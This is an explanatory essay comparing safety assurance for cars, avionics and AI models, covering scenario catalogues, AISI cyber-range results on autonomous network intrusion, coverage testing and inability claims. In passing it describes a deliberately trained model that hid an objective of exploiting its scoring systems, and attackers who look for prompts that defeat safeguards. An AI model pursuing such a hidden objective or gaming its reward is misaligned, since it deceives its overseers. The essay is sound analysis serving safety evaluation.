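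Engineers deal with known unsafe scenarios by improving the car or by restricting its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. For example, they could lower its top speed in the rain. They look for unknown unsafe scenarios by driving on varied roads and running randomised simulations, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Nobody can count the unknown unsafe scenarios directly. Engineers can track how often testing turns up something new, but a falling rate may only mean that they keep testing similar scenarios. Nolte and colleagues argue that developers of automated cars cannot foresee every situation, so they must monitor the cars on the road and reassess the risk when an assumption proves wrong. In severe cases, they might have to ground the fleet.

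A newly discovered scenario should also be added to the catalogue, with links to requirements and tests. ISO 21448 does not specifically require such links. Nolte and Maurer point out that it describes traceability only as "desirable".

ISO 34502, published in 2022, sets out a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation on motorways and similar roads. Engineers build scenarios from three things that make driving difficult: limits on what the car can perceive, the behaviour of other traffic (such as a cut-in), and disturbances to the car's own movement (such as a slippery surface). The framework focuses on collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so a crash after a two-metre cut-in on ice would not necessarily count against the car.

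This approach gives engineers a systematic way to fill a catalogue and a reason to exclude impossible cases, but they still have to decide what is reasonably foreseeable.

### Waymo and the construction zones

In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its driverless cars had entered a section of Route 101 that was closed for construction on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past a "traffic break", in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries.

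A gap in the catalogue doesn't explain the construction closure, because roadworks have been part of the PEGASUS layers for years. In *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the DMV told KQED that it had already imposed restrictions and that corrective actions had followed similar incidents on 18 May. KQED links to a June TechCrunch report about Waymo's recall of nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them driving into highway construction zones. By November, this was a known unsafe scenario in the terms of ISO 21448.

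The problem was therefore probably at a lower level. Waymo's engineers may have left out a parameter, such as the way workers mark a closure, or tested too few of its values. They may also have tested the right cases but misjudged how well the fix would work elsewhere. Public reports don't establish which. A reviewer who only checked whether the catalogue included "construction zone" would have missed any of these problems.

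The traffic break is harder to classify because the patrol car is a moving road user that also acts as a temporary sign to stay back. A catalogue that covers police cars and road signs separately could miss this combination. It is not public whether Waymo had listed it.

The DMV's order removed freeways from the cars' permitted operating conditions in California until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every market, not just in California. This was the kind of response to field evidence that Nolte and colleagues call for, though Waymo had already had to halt freeway rides once that year.

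### An AI scenario at the same levels

An AI developer could begin with a functional scenario such as "an AI model breaks into a well-defended company network without human help". OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold is also at this level. One way for a model to reach it is to plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. A developer can't test for this directly, because the description doesn't specify how well defended the target is or how much the attacker can spend.

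The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a concrete test of this kind on 1 December 2026. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to attack. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new range, Zero Energy, built to test whether models can find and exploit a way through a company network by themselves.

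The table below sets out an invented logical scenario, with the conditions of the AISI test on the right:

| Parameter | Some possible values | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| User's skill | No user, beginner, professional | No user |
| Tools | Chat window, standard hacking tools, custom software | Known tools, plus some that the models built or repaired |
| Spending per attempt | $50, $500, $5,000 | Median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra |
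| Defences | Weak network, hardened network, hardened network with active defenders | Hardened network, no active defenders |
| Safeguards | On, off | Off |
| Starting access | None, one staff account, wider access | More than AISI intended, because of a setup error |

Even this coarse version has 486 combinations. A few make no sense, such as a model with no user and only a chat window. Menzel and colleagues' rule that scenarios must not contain inconsistencies would exclude these.

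Developers can explore such a family much as car testers explore cut-ins. Stormbreaker, a tool described by the US Department of Energy, lets users vary one or more components, such as the prompt or the tools, and measure the effect. Its "limit discovery" method makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails, which is close to searching for the smallest survivable gap in a cut-in.

### What the Zero Energy result covers

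GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, though one run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve successes are strong evidence about this one concrete scenario. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than one time in 20. Repeated runs are useful because the model can take a different route each time, but like 12 repeats of a single cut-in, they give much less information about other networks.

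Some conclusions extend to similar cases. A model that succeeds against a hardened network would probably succeed against a similar network with weaker defences, and a model that fails with an advantage would probably fail without it. The setup error therefore weakens the evidence that the Astra models could break in from the intended starting point but, if Sol had the same extra access, strengthens the evidence that Sol could not.

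However, Sol's failure with one computing budget does not show that it would fail with a larger one. AISI has found that raising an AI agent's budget changes its measured capability, and even how fast the best models appear to be improving. The record of Sol's failure therefore needs to include the budget.

Turning the safeguards off was right for the first stage of an "if-then" decision. But as AISI notes, the results do not show how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on, so the second stage needs other evidence.

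The lack of active defenders is a forward gap that AISI has known about for some time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticised simpler hacking puzzles for representing defensive monitoring poorly and described plans for ranges with defensive tools. AISI wrote in 2026 that its ranges still lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. A model that tries hundreds of noisy approaches might do well on such a range. The Zero Energy result does not show whether a competent security team would catch that model within minutes or whether the model would learn to be quiet.

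AISI said that the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded. The two results are compatible because "hardened" covers many concrete targets, and AISI and Irregular chose different ones.

### Known routes and unknown ones

Zero Energy differs from AISI's earlier ranges in a way that matters for the unknown part of ISO 21448's table. One of these earlier ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network along a planned route of 32 steps. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The designers knew the dangerous route beforehand, and the test measured how far along it a model could get.

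Zero Energy has no planned route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models identified attack paths that nobody had placed on purpose. In effect, the test turned unknown unsafe scenarios into known ones. A test drive can also reveal a danger that an automated car's engineers missed, but the car doesn't search for dangers.

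The drawback is that partial results are harder to interpret. Testers can report that a model completed 22 of 32 planned steps, but a network without a planned route has no such list. When Sol failed, testers could not tell how close it came by counting steps.

### Frequencies and adversaries

The comparison between cars and AI models is weakest in the parameters. Speed, distance and grip are physical quantities with natural limits. Engineers can measure how often each value occurs, and Menzel and colleagues suggest taking terms for road features from Germany's guidelines for building motorways. No equivalent guidelines exist for "tools" or "defences". Budget is a number, but nobody has a reliable distribution of how much criminals would spend on a model for each attack.

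Physical parameters also have a natural order. All else being equal, a shorter gap leaves less room to brake, so engineers can reason from one case to its neighbours. Difficulty for an AI model is less predictable. In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, which use real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14%, 15% and 17%, improving slightly at each supposedly harder level. Small samples might explain some of this, but the results are a reason for caution about the shortcut of testing only the easiest attacks.

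A more serious difference is that attackers choose their cases, which also makes exposure hard to rate. Suppose an automated car would crash in one cut-in out of a million. Other drivers rarely try to cause a crash, so the car would meet that case about once in every million cut-ins. But if an AI model's safeguards fail for one prompt in a million, an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time and share it with others. The average failure rate, which testers estimate by sampling ordinary use, is then a poor measure of the danger.

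For misuse scenarios, developers should therefore put more effort into searching for the worst case and less into sampling typical users. Excluding unlikely cases is also riskier than for cars, because an attacker may look for those cases. ISO 34502 does not cover misuse or cybersecurity, so the car framework offers little help here.

The tester may not control all the parameters during a single run. In the Zero Energy runs, the models built and repaired their own tools, so the tools they had at the end differed from those AISI had provided at the start. A car, by contrast, can't change the grip of the road to make a test easier.

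## Finding functions that no requirement asked for

Driving scenarios and cyber ranges start from something someone has decided to test. Engineers also need to start from the finished system and look for things it does that nobody asked for. In software, they do this with structural coverage, which measures how much of the code runs during tests written from requirements.

### Looking for code that never ran

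Tests written from requirements can show that software does what it should, but not that it does nothing else, because nobody writes a test for a function they don't know about. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that the committee behind the 1992 aviation standard chose structural coverage as a feasible way to deal with this problem. Structural coverage would reveal the mechanics' spoiler command, for example.

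Engineers first check that every requirement has adequate tests and then measure which code those tests ran. If the tests missed some code, engineers have to find out why and write any new test from a requirement. They can't just read the missed code and write a test that runs it, because that test would not explain why the code exists. Pothon reports that DO-178C now makes this rule explicit.

Coverage tools usually add small probes to the program to record which code runs. This changes the program, so Hayhurst and colleagues want engineers to show that the probes neither hide nor cause errors, usually by running the same tests with and without them.

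### Statement, decision and condition coverage

DO-178C uses three measures of structural coverage:

- **Statement coverage** (Levels A to C): every statement runs at least once.
- **Decision coverage** (Levels A and B): every true-or-false decision comes out both ways, and the tests use every entry and exit point.
- **Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC** (Level A): the tests also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

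A condition is a single true-or-false part of a decision, such as "left strut compressed". The ground-spoiler rule has the form (A AND B) OR C, where A is "left strut compressed", B is "right strut compressed" and C is "wheels spinning". "TTF" means that A and B are true and C is false.

The rule is one line of code, so a single test gives full statement coverage. Decision coverage takes two tests, such as TTF (on the ground) and FFF (in the air). Both tests would pass even if the programmer had mistakenly typed "or" between the two struts or had left out the wheels.

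MC/DC needs a pair of tests for each condition:

| Condition | Tests that differ only in this condition | Is the aircraft on the ground? |
|---|---|---|
| A: left strut compressed | TTF and FTF | True, then false |
| B: right strut compressed | TTF and TFF | True, then false |
| C: wheels spinning | TFF and TFT | False, then true |

Two of the tests appear in more than one pair, so four tests are enough. Testing every combination would take eight.

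A decision with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues include data on logic from five airborne systems, in which two expressions had at least 36 conditions. For 36 independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests. Testing every combination would take 68.7 billion tests, or about 22 years at 100 tests a second.

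The test cases described earlier for LLR1 used FFT instead of TFT. No other test in that set differs from FFT only in the wheels, so on a strict reading the set does not show that the wheels matter. But the strut part of the rule is false in both TFF and FFT, so only the wheels can explain the different outcomes. Pothon reports that regulators had already accepted this reasoning, called masking MC/DC, in practice, and that the 2011 definition officially permits it.

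Level A applicants also have to check for functions that the compiler added. Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015), in *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, describe a tool for tracing machine code back to source code, which they developed for an Airbus control system. Certification authorities accepted the process for Level A.

### What to do about uncovered code

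NASA's *SWE-189*, a handbook page on code coverage, lists four reasons why code might not run. Here they are applied to the spoiler software, with DO-178C's remedies:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | A programmer added a check for impossible strut readings, which the aircraft needs but nobody specified | Write the requirement, tell the safety assessors if it is derived, and test the code against it |
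| Missing test | The wheel-sensor filter has a requirement, but nobody tested it | Write a test from the requirement |
| Extraneous code | The mechanics' command, if the aircraft doesn't need it | Remove it |
| Deactivated code | Code for another version of the aircraft with an extra strut | Show that it can't run by accident on this version, and test it for the version that uses it |

Dead code is extraneous code that cannot run, such as an instruction after a point where the program always stops. The mechanics' command is extraneous but not dead, because pressing the right button would run it.

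Deactivated code is included on purpose. NASA describes it as having no requirement in the current system, while Pothon says that under DO-178C it traces to requirements. These descriptions are compatible if the requirement belongs to another version of the aircraft. Under DO-178C, applicants should plan for deactivated code from the start and design a way to keep it switched off. An engineer who finds an unused function years later may not be able to tell whether it is deactivated or extraneous unless somebody recorded why it was there.

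A coverage gap can also expose a coding mistake. In one of Hayhurst and colleagues' exercises, the requirement is "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" means exactly one of the two is true. The programmer types "B and (B xor C)", and all four tests pass. Those tests would give full MC/DC for the correct code, but they leave a gap in coverage of the faulty code. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to fill the gap could write a test with A true, B false and C true. The result should be true, but the program returns false.

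### A satellite with unspecified features

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software*, tried structural coverage on about 6,000 lines of code that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a small satellite MIT was building for NASA to study gamma-ray bursts. They tested the software from its specification, measured MC/DC coverage, and wrote extra tests for the code the first tests had missed.

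Much of the uncovered code handled errors, such as a failed sensor. Some of it, including a check for impossible voltage readings, was not in the specification, so nobody could have derived a test for it. The team also found and removed dead code. Most of the extra tests showed that the software was correct, but one that simulated a faulty magnetic sensor crashed the program.

One error involved the satellite's four solar paddles. An early version of the software stored a 1 when the paddles were open. Programmers later gave each paddle its own bit, so the value for "all open" became 15, but parts of the code still checked for 1. With all four paddles open, the software therefore used figures for how the satellite turns with its paddles folded. The two sets of figures were so similar that the original test results looked normal. The coverage results exposed the mistake by showing that one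 branch of the code had never run.

Coverage analysis and the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. MC/DC was not much harder to achieve than decision coverage, because only 11% of decisions had more than one condition.

The study is better evidence for structural coverage in general than for MC/DC. The one problem that only MC/DC caught was harmless, and decision coverage could also have caught the paddle error. Dupuy and Leveson describe it as a single data point, and they had no comparison team that spent the same extra time on more tests from the specification. Such a team might have thought to simulate a failed sensor, but it would have had no reason to test a voltage check that the specification didn't mention.

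### Whether high coverage means good tests

Finding a gap is useful, but a team with 95% coverage doesn't necessarily have better tests than a team with 80%. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random sets of tests from five large Java programs. They introduced small errors into the programs and counted how many each set caught. Among sets of the same size, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the number of errors caught, and stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative. They concluded that coverage helps identify poorly tested code but is a bad target.

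Holmes later co-wrote a critique of this method, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which showed that correlations based on random test sets of equal size can be misleading. For example, 42% of the available tests detected one real fault, so almost any random set would find it and no measure of test quality could predict which sets did. The researchers then built test sets for 231 real faults by choosing tests that increased coverage. On average, these sets were more likely to find the fault than random sets of the same size.

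The results are worse when a tool writes tests purely to reach a coverage target. Gay, Staats and colleagues studied seven systems in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, including four from the avionics company Rockwell Collins. On those four, tests generated for three common kinds of coverage, including MC/DC, found up to 40.6% fewer faults than the same number of random tests. On the other three, they did at least as well as random tests. Subsets of random tests chosen to preserve coverage sometimes found up to 13.1% more faults than random tests alone. This supports the aviation rule that engineers should write the tests first and measure coverage afterwards.

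Evidence from released software is also discouraging. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes a study of 100 open-source Java projects in which Kochhar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a project's test coverage and its number of bugs after release. But projects with more users might have more of their bugs reported, so this is weak evidence about the tests themselves.

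Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, collected about 101,000 tests written by 11 language models. Coverage was a useful indicator of which models' tests would catch bugs introduced later if the models had seen correct code, but it was unreliable if the code already contained the bug. Romanski's warning about tests generated from code therefore applies to language models too.

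Coverage is also uninformative when nearly every set of tests scores close to the maximum. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), line coverage was near 100% and had a correlation of only 0.11 with the share of errors deliberately added to the code that the tests caught.

### Faults in code that did run

Full coverage shows only that the tests ran the code in some circumstances. Suppose the spoiler software counts its 50-millisecond cycles in a counter that returns to zero after 65,536. If the software treats zero as a restart, and disarms the spoilers on a restart, it will disarm them about 55 minutes into the flight. Ten-minute tests could run every line without revealing this.

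A programmer can also make MC/DC easier to satisfy by splitting a decision in two. Suppose the first line combines the struts and the second adds the wheels, and the programmer has again typed "or" between the struts. The tests TTF, FTT, TFT, FFF and FFT would give full MC/DC on both lines. They would also all pass if the tester checked only the final answer, because the wheels are spinning in every test where just one strut is compressed. The aircraft could still raise its spoilers with only one strut compressed and its wheels not spinning.

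Gay and colleagues tested a stricter version of MC/DC, in which each condition's effect must reach a result the tester checks. Tests generated for this version generally found at least as many faults as random tests. In the split example, the stricter version would require a test with one strut compressed and the wheels still, which would expose the error.

Structural coverage is even less informative when a program's behaviour depends on data. If one line looks up a braking setting in a table of 10,000 entries, a single test covers the line and leaves 9,999 entries untried. DO-178C has separate objectives for data files that engineers can change without changing the program. According to Pothon, these objectives require checks that the values are correct and that the file contains nothing unintended.

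### Neuron coverage

This problem is extreme in neural networks. The code that runs a language model is mostly arithmetic, and a single prompt can exercise nearly all of it. The model's abilities depend on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set through automated training. Nobody can write a requirement for the correct value of a single weight, and the same weights may contribute to a chemistry answer and a poem. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers train these models on simple objectives, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover their capabilities afterwards.

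In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute called neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen level during at least one test. A neuron in such a network is a small unit that combines numbers and passes on a result. The team's tool, DeepXplore, searched for inputs that activated new neurons and made similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors, including cases where a self-driving network steered the wrong way. Other researchers soon proposed finer measures, including one modelled on MC/DC.

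Later experiments undermined the idea. In 2019 Zenan Li and colleagues found no strong correlation between such measures and the number of ordinary images a network misclassified. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that pushing for higher neuron coverage produced tests that detected fewer defects and looked less natural.

DeepXplore found real errors, but it may have found them more by looking for disagreements between networks than by measuring coverage. An engineer who finds an unused line of code can usually read it and ask what it is for. It is much harder to tell what an inactive neuron is for, and an active neuron may take part in many functions, only some of which the tests examined.

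### Searching for unrequested capabilities

Developers can instead search a model's behaviour for capabilities and then check which ones they expected. In 2025 Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune described a way to automate the search, called automated capability discovery. One model acts as a scientist and invents tasks for the model under test, which can be a copy of the same model. The scientist model tries to make each new task different from earlier ones, and it scores the answers. Lu and colleagues applied the method to models from several developers and generated thousands of tasks, which they grouped into broader areas of strength and weakness.

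A developer could compare those groups with its harm scenarios and treat any unmatched group as a possible orphan. However, the method covers only tasks that the scientist model can generate and score. It might easily show that a model is good at puzzles about clocks, but not whether the model's advice would fix a failed laboratory experiment.

In open-ended red teaming, people similarly look for dangerous behaviour without a fixed list of tests. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this approach on a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the systems that scored its answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

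This is encouraging evidence that investigators can find an unrequested objective, at least when they know there is something to find. But the evidence comes from one model with one planted objective. The successful teams also had the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much they could have learned from the weights alone.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, comes closest to reading unexplained code. With a complete account of a model's mechanisms, developers could in principle look for any that no intended use explains. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey wrote in the team's priorities update that a complete account had proved difficult and that translating internal activity into text was turning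 out to be easier. Tools that do this translation are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

A monitor that translates a model's activity into text could reveal a capability when the model uses it, but not before. Engineers can count the statements in a program, so structural coverage can show that 3% of them never ran. Nobody has an equivalent count of a model's capabilities, so a developer can list the unexpected ones it has found but can't tell what share it has missed.

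### Sending capabilities back to threat modelling

It can be hard to say whether anyone requested a capability, as developers' accounts of their models' cyber abilities show. OpenAI said in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. Two months later, Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview for its strong cyber abilities, which it attributed to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

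In traceability terms, OpenAI had something like a requirement for finding vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's model had an orphan. But the threat is much the same, because a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. If a developer sent its threat modellers only the capabilities it hadn't asked for, they wouldn't see the ones it had trained for. The better test is whether a capability goes beyond what the threat modellers have already considered. DO-178C now treats derived requirements similarly, since a requirement with a parent can still count as derived if it adds something the parent doesn't cover.

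The main objection is that there would be too many capabilities to review. Nobody asked for most of what a general-purpose model can do, and most of it is harmless. If automated discovery produced 3,000 tasks and specialists spent 20 minutes on each, the review would take 1,000 hours. Sorting the tasks into 60 groups and spending an hour on each group would take 60 hours, but reviewers could miss a dangerous ability in a group labelled "translation" or "customer service".

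Developers could reduce that risk by asking whether each capability would help with a step in an existing harm scenario, suggest a new scenario, or contradict an assumption behind an earlier decision. Suppose testers find that a model is unusually good at calming angry customers in 40 languages. The developer may have trained it to do that, but the same skill could help the criminal group from the earlier example negotiate a ransom, a step that no test covered. The threat modellers should therefore hear about the skill even if it traces to a legitimate requirement.

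The remedies are more limited than in aviation. An engineer can delete the mechanics' spoiler command, but a developer can't remove a model's ability to negotiate ransoms by deleting a few lines of code. The developer may have to restrict access or add safeguards instead, and those could also make the model worse at customer service. Aircraft engineers send derived requirements to the safety assessors during design, while an AI developer often learns what a model can do only after paying to train it. The threat modellers therefore need the authority to delay a release, or their review may come too late to affect it.

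## Showing that a system will not or cannot do something

A search for unexpected capabilities can find some of them, but it can't show that none remain. Engineers have the same problem whenever a requirement contains the words "shall not". For example, a requirement might be that the spoiler software shall not raise the spoilers in flight. If they rise in a single test, the software violates the requirement. But even if they stay down in a thousand tests, some untested combination of sensor noise and timing could still raise them.

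Tests can't cover every case of a requirement, whether it demands a behavior or forbids one. But if the spoilers must rise within a second of touchdown, testers know which second to watch, whereas a ban on raising them in flight applies to every moment of every flight.

### Turning a ban into a condition

NASA's *Software Safety Analysis*, a page of guidance for spacecraft projects, separates functions that must work from functions that must not work. Deploying solar panels is both, because panels that never open can't supply power and panels that open too early could hit the fairing, the shell that protects the spacecraft during launch.

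In NASA's example, engineers restate the ban on early deployment as a condition they can test. The power unit accepts the command to power the panel motors only when the spacecraft is in a state called "Solar Array Deploy Prep". If the spacecraft has 12 states, a tester can send the command in the other 11 and check that the unit rejects it. An interlock works in much the same way. For example, the software for a wind tunnel will not start the turbine unless the access door is locked. NASA also wants software to alert the crew or ground operators when it rejects a hazardous command.

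An interlock can pass all its tests and still fail to prevent the hazard if its condition is poorly chosen. The ground-spoiler rule is an interlock, and it would pass its tests even if "struts compressed or wheels spinning" were a poor definition of being on the ground.

NASA also requires that no single software event or action initiate a known hazard. To deploy a parachute, for instance, the software might need an "arm" command and then a "fire" command within five seconds. In NASA's version, each command closes one side of the firing circuit, and the two commands have very different bit patterns. But a stored script can send both commands at once, which removes the protection, so analysts have to search every script that could run, including test scripts.

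Extra conditions can also stop a system from acting when it should. If the panels open only when three signals agree, an accidental deployment is less likely, but one broken sensor can keep them from opening at all. Letting any one of the three signals open the panels makes a failure to open less likely but an accidental deployment more likely.

### Removing the means and separating the parts

Engineers can also make the forbidden action physically impossible. During ground tests, restraint pins keep the solar panels closed even if the software is completely wrong. This is the strongest protection in NASA's example, but it works only while nobody needs the panels to open, so someone has to remove the pins before launch.

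Another approach is to separate the parts, so that several would have to fail together. The spacecraft in NASA's example uses three wires to detect when the fairing has separated. The wires break at separation, and deployment starts once two of them have broken. The hazard report claimed that the wires were independent, but the analysis found that two of them shared an electronic converter, so a single fault could affect both signals. Testing each wire separately would not have revealed this.

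Separation is even harder to achieve with software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same job. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. An AI model's refusals and a separate filter on its answers may have the same weakness, since an unusual phrasing could confuse both.

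### Formal proof

A proof can cover every input. The spoiler rule has three conditions, which can combine in eight ways. In three of these combinations, the wheels are still and at least one strut is extended. The rule gives "not on the ground" for all three, which proves that it never gives "on the ground" in that situation. Most programs have too many inputs to list, so engineers reason mathematically about the code and use another program to check the reasoning.

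Formal verification used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first fixed bugs it had found. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

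No amount of testing could establish that, but the proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that any proof can contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Machine checking greatly reduces the first problem but does little about the second. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, added that nobody was collecting evidence of how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

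Proofs about large neural networks are not yet feasible. Levy and Perl write that exact methods become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. In one comparison, an exact method took hours on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and timed out on slightly larger ones.

Even with a faster method, developers would still have to define what to prove. "Memory error" has an exact definition, but nobody has written one for "helps a novice through a dangerous experiment". Developers can prove properties of the ordinary software around a model, for example that the program running the model's commands never opens a network connection. That would help contain the model, but it would not limit what the same model could do in somebody else's software.

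### What failure-free tests can show

Without a proof, engineers can use tests to put an upper limit on how often a system fails. Suppose that each test has the same chance *p* of failing and that the tests are independent. The chance of passing *n* tests in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper limit, engineers look for the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

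(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 tests with no failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in at most 1% of cases.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a flight-control system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to about 340 years. Fixing a fault would restart the count, because the fixed software would not be the program they had tested.

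The target is not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini note that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how quickly failures become rarer, and extend the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They would have to wait an average of 340,000 years for the 23rd bug alone to appear. (It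 is a coincidence that this matches the earlier figure.)

Another shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. That could work for a system that handles one input a month, which might need only 16 days of testing. But a flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests would take far longer.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should expect of software that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will survive another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and about one chance in 1,000 of surviving another million. An engineer who is confident that it will survive another million hours must therefore have been confident before testing began.

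A good record on earlier projects could justify only some of that confidence. If a company's method has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, the same kind of calculation gives an 11/12 chance of success on the next one, or about an 8% chance of failure.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, so engineers can simulate far more hours of operation. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their basic message still held, because doubts about the simulator and about the program that judges its results matter more as simulated hours increase. They also objected to being cited for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence engineers can feasibly collect.

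### Driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same calculation to automated cars. The US traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars were no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

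That is the best case, in which the cars kill no one. If they killed people at about the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is almost exactly the first target. The company says this is too few miles to compare its fatal crashes with those of human drivers. It doesn't report deaths separately, so the total doesn't show that Waymo drove that far without a death. The total also combines many software releases, but the 3/*n* limit assumes that the system doesn't change.

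Waymo has much stronger evidence on more common crashes. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Road testing can therefore show fairly quickly whether a car causes too many injuries, but it takes far longer to show whether it causes too many deaths.

### "Will not" and "cannot"

The solar panels cannot open while the restraint pins are in place. Once someone removes the pins, engineers can claim only that the software will not open the panels under the conditions they have checked.

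An AI developer can claim that a model will not help with a harmful task, because it refuses or a filter stops its answer, or that it cannot help, because it lacks the ability. A refusal is not evidence of inability, and someone who steals the weights can remove the filter and train the model to stop refusing. Testers therefore need to keep the safeguards on when checking the first claim and turn them off when checking the second.

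Removing the ability is the closest equivalent to the restraint pins. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of several fairly small models. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning (further training) on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of text). But they could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt, so whether a model "cannot" do something also depends on what an attacker can add.

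### What an inability claim says

Goemans and colleagues built their safety case on a claim of this kind. An exact version needs a model, a harmful task, a budget and a success rate that the developer considers too high:

*For every method of eliciting the ability that costs no more than the budget, the model's success rate on the task stays below the stated rate.*

To show that a model cannot do a task, testers would have to show that every method of getting it to do the task fails. A method could be a clever prompt, a set of software tools, a month of fine-tuning, or a combination that nobody has invented yet. If any one of them works, the claim is false. Testers can try only some of these methods, so their best result shows only that the model can do at least that well.

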